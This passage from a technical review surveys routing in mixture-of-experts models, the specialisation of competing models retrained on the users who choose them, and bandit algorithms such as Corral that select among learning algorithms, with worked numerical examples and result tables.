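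Developers often turn off load balancing for reinforcement learning. *ReLibra* (2026) explains that the experts have already formed by then, but notes that their loads become more skewed and less stable. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) found that every training method it compared on Qwen3-30B-A3B made routing more concentrated than in the starting model, and that ordinary reinforcement learning had the largest effect.

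### Router and expert weights with a shared history

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that training ties each expert to its own row r_i of the router's matrix. The expert's score for a token x is the product r_i·x, so the gradient on r_i is a multiple of x. The neurons at the expert's input also multiply their weights by x, so the gradients on those weights are multiples of x too. Top-k selection limits both updates to the chosen experts, so over many steps a row and its expert's input weights become weighted sums of the same tokens.

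The weights in the two sums can differ, even in sign, so a shared history does not guarantee that the row and the input weights end up alike. The common optimiser AdamW weakens the link further by rescaling each coordinate separately. Ahrac and colleagues therefore looked for the link in three trained models: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In all three, a selected expert's input neurons tended to respond more strongly when the router gave that expert a higher score. Selected experts also responded more strongly than unselected ones in all 16 layers of OLMoE, but in the other two models this difference was close to zero for one of the two input matrices.

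To test whether experts use the information in the router's rows, they removed the part of each selected expert's input that lay along that expert's router row, one OLMoE layer at a time. They kept the choice of experts and their weights fixed. For comparison, they removed each of 32 other directions from the same expert's input weights, perpendicular to the row. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing the other directions. In layer 13, it slightly lowered the loss. Removing the router's direction raised the loss more than removing any of the other 32 in only one layer, though it usually ranked among the top five.

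According to Ahrac and colleagues, the auxiliary loss breaks this coupling. Its P_i terms depend on the probabilities of all the experts, so every token contributes a gradient to every router row, including the rows of experts that never process it. They trained two roughly billion-parameter models from the same starting values on about 50 billion tokens, one with the auxiliary loss and the other with only biases. They measured the average cosine similarity between router rows, which is 1 for rows pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In three layers it was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the auxiliary loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it.

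A router with similar rows can still route well. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.8, but the difference between the two scores stays the same for every token, so the router makes the same choices. Routing gets worse only if the differences between rows shrink, and the similarity figures do not measure those differences directly.

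It is also unclear how much of the similarity comes from balancing. Ahrac and colleagues suggest that the rows all absorb the average token. But the auxiliary loss's pushes on a token's scores always add up to zero, as in the table, so under plain gradient descent it can't move all the rows in the same direction. The model with the auxiliary loss also had a *router z-loss*, a penalty on the overall level of the scores, which does push every score the same way. A third model with only the z-loss would help separate the two effects. The removal test also suggests that "breaks" is too strong, since OLMoE was trained with an auxiliary loss and its experts still relied on the router's directions.

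### A router that only tracks averages

If each row summarises the tokens its expert has received, a running average of those tokens might largely replace it. Ahrac and colleagues tested this with a *K-means router*, which keeps a running average, or centroid, of the tokens sent to each expert and sends each new token to the experts with the most similar centroids. Biases keep the load even, but no part of the router learns by gradient descent.

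The table compares it to the two earlier models and to one that used both biases and a mild penalty on uneven load within each text sequence. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Overload* is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, so 0.5 means 50% more tokens than average.

| Routing method | Training perplexity | Perplexity on held-out web text | Overload |
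|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 0.526 |
| Biases and sequence penalty | 15.03 | 20.44 | 0.102 |
| Biases only | 15.01 | 20.40 | 0.084 |
| K-means router | 15.40 | 21.01 | 0.037 |

The K-means router had the most even load, and its training perplexity was only 2.6% higher than the learned router with biases. It gets no direct information about which expert would predict a token best, so the small gap suggests that much of the benefit of routing comes from the experts adapting to a stable grouping of tokens, and a smaller part from the router learning what each expert does well. The gap was largest on rare words and on tokens that fell between two groups, which a group average represents poorly. The comparison covers only one model size.

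Here, training perplexity was only 0.5% higher with the auxiliary loss than with biases alone. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found the opposite ranking. At 10.3 billion parameters and 67 billion training tokens, their model with the auxiliary loss averaged 0.6625 over seven benchmarks, compared with 0.6431 for the one with biases. The gap was wider between a smaller pair of models, which they suggest may be due to small batches. It therefore remains unclear which method trains the better model.

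### Equal use and specialisation

A router that picked experts at random would balance the load on average, but its experts would have nothing to specialise in. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that the usual balancing methods use router scores and batch totals. These methods can bring neglected experts back into use, but they give the router no information about which other expert would have predicted a particular token better.

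Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace specialisation to how the model represents tokens. The router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and usually the same experts. Tokens with different vectors may still share experts. They observed this pattern in five models. If a model represents legal and medical text differently, its router can send them to different experts, but the resulting groups of tokens need not match subjects that people would recognise.

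The experts a model uses often do not match the content of the text. The three researchers passed solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions through several mixture-of-experts models and compared the experts that handled most of the tokens. Solutions to the same question written by two different language models shared only about 60% of these experts, about the same as solutions to different questions written by one language model. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model read them. The experts diverged once the model began generating its answer to the exam question, so testing prompts alone would not have revealed the difference.

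Balancing affects which differences between tokens the router can use. Suppose each token's vector is a shared part plus a part of its own. The shared part pushes all tokens towards the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for small scores and a simplified penalty, that a nearly balanced router must give the shared part almost the same score for every expert, so it no longer affects the choice. This helps when the shared part carries little information. In a small batch, however, the shared part may represent the topic. If all the tokens come from one medical article, balancing that batch prevents the router from using the fact that they are medical.

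*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) makes the same point about balancing within a single text sequence, which sends closely related tokens to different experts. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues found that specialisation disappeared when they applied the penalty to small batches instead of large ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that their own result may explain this finding, which is plausible, but they did not train models to test it.

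Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, define specialisation by what each expert learns from. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks and measured *gradient-mass purity*, the share of an expert's total gradient size that comes from its dominant task. They also tested a router rewarded for grouping examples whose gradients point the same way. For each expert, the reward is the squared length of the sum of the gradients it receives, divided by the expert's load.

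For example, suppose three gradients of length 1 are split between two experts. Gradients 1 and 2 have a dot product of 0.9, and the other two pairs each have a dot product of 0.2. Assigning gradients 1 and 2 to the same expert gives 1.9 + 1 = 2.9, while pairing either of them with gradient 3 gives 2.2. The table shows averages over two models whose original weights stayed frozen, with eight small trainable experts added to each.

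| Router training | Accuracy | Variance of load | Gradient-mass purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9% | 0.031 | 43.7% |
| With load penalty | 75.6% | 0.010 | 44.3% |
| With Switch-style auxiliary loss | 75.7% | 0.008 | 44.2% |
| With gradient reward | 77.0% | 0.015 | 56.5% |

Both balancing penalties cut the variance of the load by at least two thirds but barely changed purity, and neither raised accuracy. The gradient reward raised purity by about 13 points and accuracy by 1.1 points over the task loss alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 1.5. It also made the load more even, although it does not target load directly. In a separate experiment with one expert per example, training on the task loss alone sent nearly all examples to a single expert in 17 of 25 runs, compared with 1 of 25 with the gradient reward. These are small fine-tuning experiments, and Li and colleagues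 did not test the method in pre-training, where a token has no task label.

An even load also doesn't prevent experts from over-specialising. Teng, Li and Wen took a model trained with the auxiliary loss and sent each token to experts in the middle of the router's ranking instead of the top ones. The average loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25. They then trained a model with extra weight on the experts with the highest losses. Its loss under the same misrouting was 7.07, and the increase caused by misrouting was 4.3% smaller. The experts handled tokens meant for others slightly better, but most of the increase in loss remained. The version with 10.3 billion parameters also scored higher on the benchmarks, at 0.6767 against 0.6625.

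### Routing as a congestion game

In a *congestion game*, players choose among resources that become less attractive as more players use them, as drivers do when they choose between roads. In routing, the tokens are the players and the experts are the resources. Some designs build this effect in directly. *PMR* (2026), for example, describes a router with congestion prices, which generally evened out the load. Removing the prices made the choice of experts vary more between inputs in one version of the router and less in another.

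Mouzouni (2026), in *Congestion or Temperature?*, asks whether ordinary trained routers behave like such a game. A token that goes to expert i pays the cost

−q_i + c·μ_i,

where q_i is the expert's quality, μ_i is its share of the tokens, and c measures how strongly crowding counts. A second constant, λ, rewards spreading choices over several experts. At equilibrium, each μ_i is proportional to exp((q_i − c·μ_i)/λ), which is a softmax with a deduction for crowding.

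The game has a potential function,

Ψ = Σ [−q_i·μ_i + (c/2)·μ_i² + λ·μ_i·log μ_i].

The first term is linear in μ_i and the other two curve upwards, so Ψ is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum, which is the only equilibrium. Every expert has a positive share there, because the slope of μ·log μ goes to minus infinity as μ approaches zero, so moving a few tokens to an empty expert always lowers Ψ. Mouzouni proves the same result for several types of token that have different scores for the experts but share the same crowding penalty.

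Mouzouni's theorem assumes that each expert's quality is fixed. In Kiselev's model, using an expert makes it more attractive, which is why two stable states can exist. If experts in the congestion game also improved with use, so that q_i included a term a·μ_i, learning would offset crowding. An even split between two otherwise equal experts would then be stable only if a were below c + 2λ. The theorem therefore applies to a router choosing among experts that are no longer training, and does not rule out collapse when the router and experts train together.

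### Fitting the game to OLMoE

Mouzouni also shows why congestion is hard to detect. When the load is nearly even, the equilibrium is almost the same as an ordinary softmax with temperature λ + c/N. For example, with two experts of qualities 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the first expert gets 73% of the tokens without congestion and 62.4% with c = 2. A softmax at temperature 2 without congestion gives it 62.2%, so it would be hard to distinguish congestion from a higher temperature using load data alone.

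Mouzouni then examined 14 public checkpoints of OLMoE, from step 5,000 to the released model, running the same 50 short texts through each. Each of the 16 layers has 64 experts. Mouzouni used an expert's average score as its quality and its average probability as its load, then fitted temperature and congestion together in every layer of every checkpoint. The best value for congestion was zero in 223 of the 224 cases. A second fitting method sometimes gave a positive value, but using it reduced the total error in the predicted shares by less than 0.002. For comparison, the loads differed by 0.096 between two samples of text run through the same model.

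A fitted value of zero does not show that routers ignore crowding, because any balancing pressure during training may already be part of the scores that Mouzouni uses as qualities. The averages also leave out much of what determines the load. On held-out text, the temperature model had an error of 0.205 and the congestion model 0.209, both about twice the difference between samples. The errors are probably this large because routers send different kinds of token to different experts.

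During training, the fitted temperature fell from 0.95 to 0.90 by step 25,000, then rose to 1.08 in the released model. The actual load balance barely changed over the same period.

The first version of Mouzouni's paper, published in April 2026 as *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, had instead reported that congestion rose from 14 to between 36 and 39 early in training and later fell from 27 to 9. Its method divided the scores by their average absolute size, so the result depended on the scores' overall level, which has no effect on routing. Adding 0.5 to every score at step 25,000 left each token's experts unchanged but raised the congestion estimate from 31.5 to 76. The method also gave estimates of up to 11.5 for simulated routers that had no congestion.

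Mouzouni withdrew the trajectory in November 2026, but it still appears in papers written before then. Kiselev's paper from May cites it for the idea that expert load goes through early balancing, stable specialisation and a late relaxation of balance. Kiselev's own equations do not depend on the trajectory.

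## Competing models retrained on the users who choose them

Companies often retrain their models on data from their customers. A music service, for example, learns from what its listeners play and skip. Listeners who dislike its recommendations may move to a competitor, whose model then learns from them. Together the users act as a selector, because their choices determine which model handles each input and which model trains on it.

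Here the selector is the users themselves, not a trained neural network. This case is still relevant to learned selectors because the main results depend only on which model receives each input and what each model trains on. A router that had learned to send every query to the model with the lowest loss would produce the same dynamics. The main difference is that users in this research choose as if they knew how well each model would serve them, while a router has to predict it. The models also belong to separate companies that share no data, and nothing penalizes uneven loads.

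### How specialisation emerges

*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of this feedback loop. Several models start with small random samples of data. Users arrive one at a time, and each picks a model, which then receives that user's data and the correct label. A user is e^α times as likely to pick a model that predicts their label correctly as one that doesn't, so α = 0 means choosing at random.

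In one simulation, four small neural networks learned to recognise five hand postures. When users chose among them at random, the networks ended up about equally good at every posture. When users nearly always picked a correct model, each network became good at one or two postures and poor at the others. In an income-prediction task with eight networks, one came to favour men and another women. The specialisms arose from chance differences in the starting data.

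Better-informed users got more accurate predictions, but accuracy also depended on the number of competitors. For one type of model on the posture data, users did best with 16 competitors. Having fewer gave users less choice, and having more left each model with too little data, because the total number of users was fixed.

### Users who shift gradually

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups of users who move gradually between services. For example, a group may multiply the fraction of its time spent on service j by exp(−γ·R_j), where R_j is its average loss there, and then rescale the fractions to add up to 1. This is a discrete-time version of the replicator dynamics that Xu, Deng and Zeng compared with softmax routing.

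The quantity that governs the outcome is the total risk,

R = Σ_i Σ_j β_i·a_ij·R_i(θ_j),

where β_i is group i's share of the population, a_ij is the fraction of its use that goes to service j, and R_i(θ_j) is its average loss there. If the models stay fixed, R is a weighted sum of the groups' losses, so a group that lowers its own loss also lowers R. If the users stay put, R is a weighted sum of the services' losses on their own users, so a service that lowers its loss by retraining lowers R as well. When the two sides take turns, R never rises.

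Users and services therefore share a reward without having agreed on one, because both gain when a user gets accurate predictions. The same argument applies to a router and its models if they all train to lower the same loss. It does not guarantee steady improvement for every group. In simulations, the losses of some groups and services rose for a time while R fell steadily.

Dean and colleagues prove that in a stable outcome each group uses only one service, unless several services are equally good for that group and none could be improved for it. An even split between identical services is usually unstable, much like the even split above the threshold in Kiselev's two-expert model. When three groups started evenly divided between two services, small disturbances led to different final divisions.

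The process closely resembles *k-means clustering*, which alternates between assigning points to their nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Like k-means, it can stop at a poor solution. Suppose three groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of users, each model is a single number θ, and the groups' losses are θ², (θ − 1)² and (θ − 6)². With two models, the total risk is lowest, at 0.225, when the two large groups share a model at θ = 0.5 and the small group has one at θ = 6. But if the first group has a model to itself, at θ = 0, and the other two groups share the second model, that model settles at about θ = 1.91. The second group's loss is slightly lower there than it would be with the first group's model, so no group switches. The total risk stays at about 2.05, about nine times the minimum.

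In these simulations, total risk fell each time a service split in two, although some groups ended up worse off. Ginart and colleagues found that too many competitors hurt users. The two results do not conflict, because Dean and colleagues let each service train on its users' true average loss, so dividing the users among more services does not reduce accuracy.

### Why the models settle

*Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024) extended the argument to services that see one user at a time. Users pick the best model with a fixed probability and otherwise choose at random. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random choices with a lasting preference for one service, perhaps out of habit or brand loyalty. Each user goes to their favourite with probability τ and otherwise to the service with the lowest loss for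 that user. The chosen service updates its model with one gradient step on that user's loss, and the other models don't change.

The potential function f is the sum of the models' losses on their own users, with each model weighted by its share of the users. Adding up by user instead of by model gives

f = average over users z of [τ·ℓ_fav(z) + (1 − τ)·min(ℓ₁(z), …, ℓ_m(z))],

where ℓ_i(z) is model i's loss on user z and ℓ_fav(z) is the loss of the user's favourite.

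A small change to model i affects f in two ways. The loss changes for the users whom model i already serves, and some users switch to it or away from it. To first order, the switching has no effect. Only users who were nearly indifferent switch, so for a change of size δ, both their number and the difference it makes to each of them are proportional to δ. Their combined effect is proportional to δ², which becomes negligible as δ shrinks. The gradient of f with respect to model i is therefore

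∇_i f = (model i's share of users) × (average gradient of its loss on those users).

This is also the direction of model i's average update, with the sign reversed. Each service considers only its own users, yet on average all the models together move straight down the slope of f. If Θ stands for the parameters of all the models, then in continuous time

dΘ/dt = −∇f, and so df/dt = −‖∇f‖² ≤ 0.

The potential falls until its gradient is zero, so the models cannot cycle.

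Real updates are noisier, since one unusual user can push a model the wrong way. The proof therefore uses steps that shrink over time, for example in proportion to 1/t. The steps have an infinite sum, so the models can still move any distance, and their squares have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise. A standard theorem on such noisy processes then shows that the models converge, with probability 1, to the set of points where ∇f = 0. The proof also assumes that losses are convex, that the parameters stay bounded, and that few users are nearly indifferent between any two different models.

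Su and Dean left one case unproved that matters for learned routers, where users choose by softmax. An improving model then also attracts users who were far from indifferent, so the gradient of the average loss depends on competitors' losses, which a service cannot see. Their simulations with softmax users converged anyway. A slightly different potential explains why. For softmax choice at temperature T, take the average over users of

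−T·log[exp(−ℓ₁/T) + … + exp(−ℓ_m/T)].

The gradient of this potential with respect to model i is the average, over users, of the probability of choosing i times the gradient of ℓ_i. This is again the model's average update with the sign reversed. The potential equals the average loss minus T times the entropy of the users' choices, so it can fall while the average loss rises.

### Step size, noise and delay

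Even a single model can fail to converge if its steps are too large. If the loss is (θ − c)² and each gradient step has size s, every update multiplies θ − c by 1 − 2s. With s = 0.1, the distance from c shrinks by a fifth each time. With s = 1, the model jumps back and forth between two points forever, and with a larger s it moves further away at every step. Dean and colleagues therefore require steps smaller than 2/L, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. In this example L = 2, so s must be below 1.

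The safe step size can also depend on how many models are learning. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) analysed a related setting in which several learners predict an outcome that their predictions influence, as when investment funds forecast prices and then trade on the forecasts. The learners share a convex potential function and converge to its minimum if their steps are small enough. But each additional learner makes the outcome respond more strongly to their combined predictions. For any fixed step size, Piliouras and Yu construct cases where enough combined influence makes the learning chaotic, so tiny differences in starting values lead to very different paths.

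Noise seems to matter less. Dean and colleagues repeated some simulations with random disturbances and with small-sample estimates, and the main results held. But if the update steps do not shrink, noise keeps the models moving around a resting point and can occasionally push them out of a shallow one.

Delay can produce a cycle even with a common reward. Suppose group A uses service 1 and group B uses service 2, but each service's model suits the other group. If the users move first, each group switches to the model that suits it, and the system settles immediately. If users and services act simultaneously on information from the previous round, the groups swap services while each service retrains for the group that is leaving, so both groups again have the wrong model. The next round restores the original state, and the cycle repeats. The proof by Dean and colleagues rules this out because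 the services retrain on the users who have already moved. With opposed rewards, cycles can occur without this delay.

Ties can also keep users from settling. If one model suits every group best and all the services have learned it, users who choose randomly between equally good services will keep switching, even though the models no longer change.

### The over-specialisation theorem

The potential f measures only how well each model serves its current users, so a model can reach a resting point while performing very poorly for most of the population.

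Narang and colleagues prove that when inherent preference governs at least half of choices (τ ≥ ½), training can leave one service's model arbitrarily worse on the whole population than the best single model. For any two numbers ε < Γ, they construct a market where a single model could have an average loss of at most ε on the whole population, but training leads to a unique outcome in which one service's model has a loss of at least Γ on that population.

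The construction has two groups that need predictions of opposite sign. Suppose group A is 10% of users and its outcomes follow y = 9x, while group B is 90% and its outcomes follow y = −x. In both groups, x has mean 0 and variance 1. A model predicts θx, so its average squared loss is (9 − θ)² for group A and (−1 − θ)² for group B. The best single model has θ = 0 and an average loss of 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.

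Group A's favourite is service 1 and group B's is service 2. Let τ = 0.6, so 60% of each group always use their favourite and the other 40% use whichever service gives them the lower loss. The free users within a group all make the same choice, so there are four possible arrangements. The table shows where the models would settle under each one.

| Where the free users go | θ of service 1 | θ of service 2 | Free users who would then switch |
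|---|---|---|---|
| A to service 1, B to service 2 | 9.00 | −1.00 | none |
| All to service 1 | 1.17 | −1.00 | group B |
| All to service 2 | 9.00 | −0.57 | group A |
| A to service 2, B to service 1 | 0.43 | −0.31 | both groups |

Only the first arrangement lasts. Service 1 then has no loss on its own users but a loss of 90 on the whole population, ten times the loss of the best single model. If group A were 1% of users, the ratio would be 100.

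The condition on τ rules out the last row of the table. At τ = 0.3, the swapped arrangement also lasts, with θ = −0.55 for service 1 and θ = 1.06 for service 2, and the starting values determine which outcome occurs. At τ = ½, the swapped arrangement would make both models identical, at θ = 0. The published proof excludes the swapped arrangement only when τ > ½.

The example also shows that poor performance on the whole population need not hurt users. In the first arrangement, every user gets perfect predictions. In the swapped arrangement at τ = 0.3, both models are close to the best single model, with whole-population losses of 9.3 and 10.1, yet users experience an average loss of 8.4. Over-specialisation harms users who end up with a model that was not trained for them, perhaps because their usual service closes or a learned router makes a mistake.

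The theorem shows that the trap can be arbitrarily bad in a specially constructed market, but not how common such markets are. Most real groups do not need opposite predictions from the same information, and a model that can tell the groups apart could serve both.

### Simulations with real data

Su and Dean had already seen milder specialisation when they trained services to predict employment from US census records. As they added services, the models became more accurate on their own users and less accurate on the whole population. Training each service only on its own users gave users lower losses than training every service on all users when users mostly chose by quality, because the models could specialise, but sharing data was better when users mostly chose at random.

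Narang and colleagues ran simulations on three datasets:

- census records of 38,221 people in Alabama, from which five models predicted employment
- film ratings from 69,474 MovieLens users, which five models predicted
- up to 30,000 Amazon reviews from nine product categories, which nine models classified as positive or negative

The experiments on census and film data grouped similar users with k-means and gave each group a favourite service. In the review data, each product category had its own favourite service.

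On all three datasets, some models did much worse on the whole population than a model trained on all the data. In one set of census runs, the worst model was about 47% accurate, slightly below chance, compared with about 79% for the model trained on all the data. On the film data, the worst model's squared error was above 5.6, compared with about 2.95. Users chose by preference only 30% of the time in these runs, so over-specialisation can also occur outside the range the theorem covers.

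### Learning from competitors' predictions

A service can't observe the users who go elsewhere, but it may be able to see how its competitors would serve them. For example, it could open an account with a competitor and record the recommendations. Narang and colleagues call this *probing*. Before training starts, a service collects a sample of inputs from the whole population, gets predictions for them from one or more competitors, and saves the predictions as labels, using the median if there are several competitors. It then trains on its own users as before and on the saved examples with weight p.

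Probing adds a fixed term to f for the loss on the saved examples, so the convergence proof still applies but the resting points move. The saved labels act as an anchor, since later training can't change them, but they are only as good as the competitors that supplied them. If B is their mean squared error and ε is the loss of the best single model, then with enough examples and suitable regularisation the probing model's loss on the whole population is at most

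6B + (6 + 2/p)·ε.

The bound is loose, but it rules out an arbitrarily large loss. B is small if the service knows which competitor is best overall, or if most competitors are good and it takes their median. B is also small, at most ε, if every competitor is a specialist and the service knows which one to query about each user.

In the experiments, users chose a service by preference 70% of the time, and one underperforming service used probing. The table shows approximate results on the whole population without probing and with the strongest probing.

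| Whom the service asked | Census accuracy | Film rating error |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's favourite service | 60% → 78% | 6.2 → 3.5 |
| The best service overall | 55% → 75% | 5.1 → 3.1 |
| All services, taking the median | 52% → 77% | 4.7 → 3.1 |

Probing needed only a few examples. On the census data, when the service queried each user's favourite model, accuracy averaged about 68% over ten runs with 5 queries, 78% with 50 and 79% with 100. Probing also helped when some queries went to the wrong competitor and when two services probed at once.

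These figures measure performance on the whole population, not how probing affects a service's existing users. In the two-group example, if service 1 collects correct labels for both groups and trains on them with p = 0.8, its θ falls from 9 to 1. Its loss on the whole population drops from 90 to 10, but its loss on its own users rises from 0 to 64. The conflict is this severe because a single number, θ, has to fit two opposite groups. Probing would increase existing users' loss less if the model had more information about its users.

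The designer of a learned selector has another remedy that a market lacks. The designer can send a candidate some inputs it would not otherwise receive, for example by using the exploration bonuses found in bandit algorithms.

### Larger models, strategic services and real users

The proofs cover convex losses, and nearly all the experiments by Narang and colleagues use linear models. They repeated the census experiment with small two-layer neural networks, over three runs, and again found over-specialisation that probing reduced. The networks of Ginart and colleagues also specialised, but both experiments used networks much smaller than a language model. Narang and colleagues did not study services that keep probing while their competitors learn. In that case, the labels would change during training and the convergence proof would no longer apply.

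The common reward also depends on services trying only to predict well for the users they have. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) analyses two platforms that instead choose their learning algorithms to attract as many users as possible. If the platforms keep their data separate, one with a weak algorithm can keep its users because the data they supply makes up for the algorithm's faults. Many equilibria are possible, and the worst leaves users no better off than if each were the platform's only user. Sharing data does not fully solve the problem, because users can then benefit from what other users' experiments reveal. Each user therefore prefers a platform that takes few risks, and the platforms explore too little.

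The favourites in the simulations by Narang and colleagues came from clusters and product categories, and real preferences may be less stable. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that users of Arena, a site where people compare the responses of language models, disagree about what makes a response good. But its data could not separate lasting differences between users from changes in one user's taste between comparisons. A single model that was told what the user likes won 68% of the time, about as often as routing across ten models. If this result holds more widely, one model that adapts to each user could replace much of the specialisation that markets and routers produce.

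## Bandit algorithms that choose among learning algorithms

A selector can protect slow learners by sometimes choosing a candidate that currently looks worse. Bandit theory studies how much of this exploration is necessary and how much loss it adds. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, an algorithm picks one of several options, or arms, in each round and sees only the result of that pick. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single arm. An algorithm has *no regret* if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that its average regret per round tends to zero. Good bandit algorithms have a regret of about √T, or 1,000 over a million rounds.

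In this setting, each arm is a learning algorithm. Papers on this problem call the selector a *master algorithm* and its candidates *base algorithms*. For example, an advertiser may have several algorithms for matching adverts to visitors and not know which will work best. In each round, the selector follows one candidate's decision and observes the loss, and only that candidate gets real feedback.

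### Why ordinary no-regret selection fails

Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, explain why a standard bandit algorithm such as EXP3 fails when its arms are themselves learning algorithms. EXP3 guarantees low regret against the candidates as they actually performed during the run. A candidate that explores a lot at first may be chosen in too few rounds to become good. The selector's regret is still low, because it is measured against that candidate's actual poor performance. In the two-model example, always choosing A gives zero regret by this measure, although B would have done better in the long run.

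Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare the selector's performance with how each candidate would have performed alone, with feedback in every round. They prove that no selector can always do well by this standard, even if one candidate would have constant regret if it ran alone.

The example has four actions with fixed losses. In environment 1, actions 1 and 2 have losses of 0.1 and 0.2 in an unknown order, and actions 3 and 4 have losses of 0.3 and 0.4. In environment 2, the two pairs of actions swap losses. Candidate 1 tries action 1 once, keeps it if the loss is 0.1 or 0.3, and switches permanently to action 2 if the loss is 0.2 or 0.4. After any other loss, it chooses between the two actions at random forever. Candidate 2 does the same with actions 3 and 4.

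Suppose the selector is in environment 2 and follows candidate 1 in the first round. It has not observed the loss of action 3, so it can't give candidate 2 the right feedback. Whatever number it supplies, candidate 2 will on average lose 0.05 more per round than the best action, and regret grows in proportion to T.

This works only because candidate 2 has to take its first step in a round when the selector does not observe it. If candidate 2 could delay that step, the selector would try it in the second round and lose almost nothing. *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) allows this delay, because in its analysis a candidate that receives no feedback keeps its state.

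Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017) prove in *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* that waiting is not enough if losses change over time. In their example, candidate 1 has two actions and runs Hedge, an algorithm that favours the action with the lowest total loss so far. Candidate 1 sees the losses of both actions, but only in rounds when the selector picks it. Candidate 2 has a single action. The table shows candidate 1's situation for T = 1,200, ignoring small terms. The deficit is how far action 1's total loss exceeds action 2's at the end of each period.

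| Rounds | Loss of action 1 | Loss of action 2 | Deficit with all feedback | Deficit candidate 1 sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 150 |
| 301–600 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 601–1,100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 1,101–1,200 | 0 | 0.5 | −50 | 0 |

In rounds 301–600, the selector can pick candidate 1 only about 200 times, because it can't yet rule out another sequence of losses in which picking candidate 1 more often would lead to high loss. Candidate 1 therefore misses 100 rounds in which action 1 is better. It still counts action 1 as 50 behind at round 1,100, so it plays action 2 almost to the end. By the end the selector is picking the right candidate, but that candidate has learned from an unrepresentative sample of rounds. The selector's total loss is at least about 595, compared with 550 for action 1, and the gap stays at 0.038 per round or more however long the run is.

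Singla and colleagues propose giving candidates less feedback. When their selector picks a candidate that had probability p of being picked, it passes on the feedback with probability η/(Np), where N is the number of candidates. Each candidate then learns from a random fraction η/N of all rounds, however often the selector picks it. With a random tenth of the feedback, candidate 1's feedback would show a deficit of about 15 after 300 rounds and about zero after 600. Candidates learn more slowly with less feedback. For candidates like Hedge, the guaranteed bound on regret is of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 over a million rounds instead of 1,000.

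### How Corral works

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, Corral, brings regret back to order √T for many kinds of candidate. All candidates propose a decision in each round, and Corral follows candidate i with probability p_i. It uses *importance weighting*, dividing the observed loss by p_i before passing it to the chosen candidate and sending every other candidate a loss of 0. A candidate with a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 0.5 receives 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The feedback is right on average but very noisy when p_i is small.

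EXP3 makes p_i shrink exponentially as a candidate's total loss grows. Corral uses a gentler rule, the *log-barrier update*:

new 1/p_i = old 1/p_i + η_i(ℓ_i − λ),

where ℓ_i is the weighted loss, η_i is a learning rate, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table compares the two rules for two candidates with the same fixed learning rate η, where D is how far the worse candidate's total loss exceeds the other's.

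| η × D | Worse candidate's probability under EXP3 | Under the log-barrier update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 5% |

At η × D = 10, EXP3 would pick the worse candidate about once in 22,000 rounds, and the log-barrier update would pick it about once in 11.

Corral also raises η_i when candidate i becomes unlikely to be chosen. Each candidate has a threshold that starts at 2N. Whenever 1/p_i passes it, Corral multiplies η_i by e^(1/ln T), about 1.11 for 10,000 rounds, and resets the threshold to 2/p_i. The higher rate lets the candidate regain probability faster if it starts doing well. Over a whole run, η_i can grow to at most about 4.2 times its starting value. Corral also spreads 1/T of the total probability evenly over all candidates, so no candidate's probability reaches zero.

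The guarantee requires candidates to be *stable*, meaning that noisy feedback raises their regret only moderately. If R(T) bounds a candidate's regret when it runs alone, and 1/p_i never exceeds ρ during the run, then its regret under Corral must be at most ρ^α·R(T) on average, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = ½ and ρ = 100, regret can be up to ten times R(T). Agarwal and colleagues show that several standard bandit algorithms are stable, with α between ¼ and ½. The candidates in their counterexample aren't stable, because a single loss of 0 makes them choose at random forever.

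Leaving out constants and logarithms, Corral's regret against a stable candidate is at most

N/η + Tη − ρ/η + ρ^α·R(T).

The first two terms are the usual regret from choosing among N arms. A small η makes the selector slow to favour a good candidate, and a large one makes it overreact to noise. The last term is the candidate's own regret, increased by noisy feedback. The negative term comes from raising the learning rate, and it is largest for the candidates that Corral rarely picked. If α = 1, the last two terms equal ρ(R(T) − 1/η), which is negative when η is below 1/R(T). The regret from starvation then cancels, and a suitable η gives a total of about √(NT) + N·R(T).

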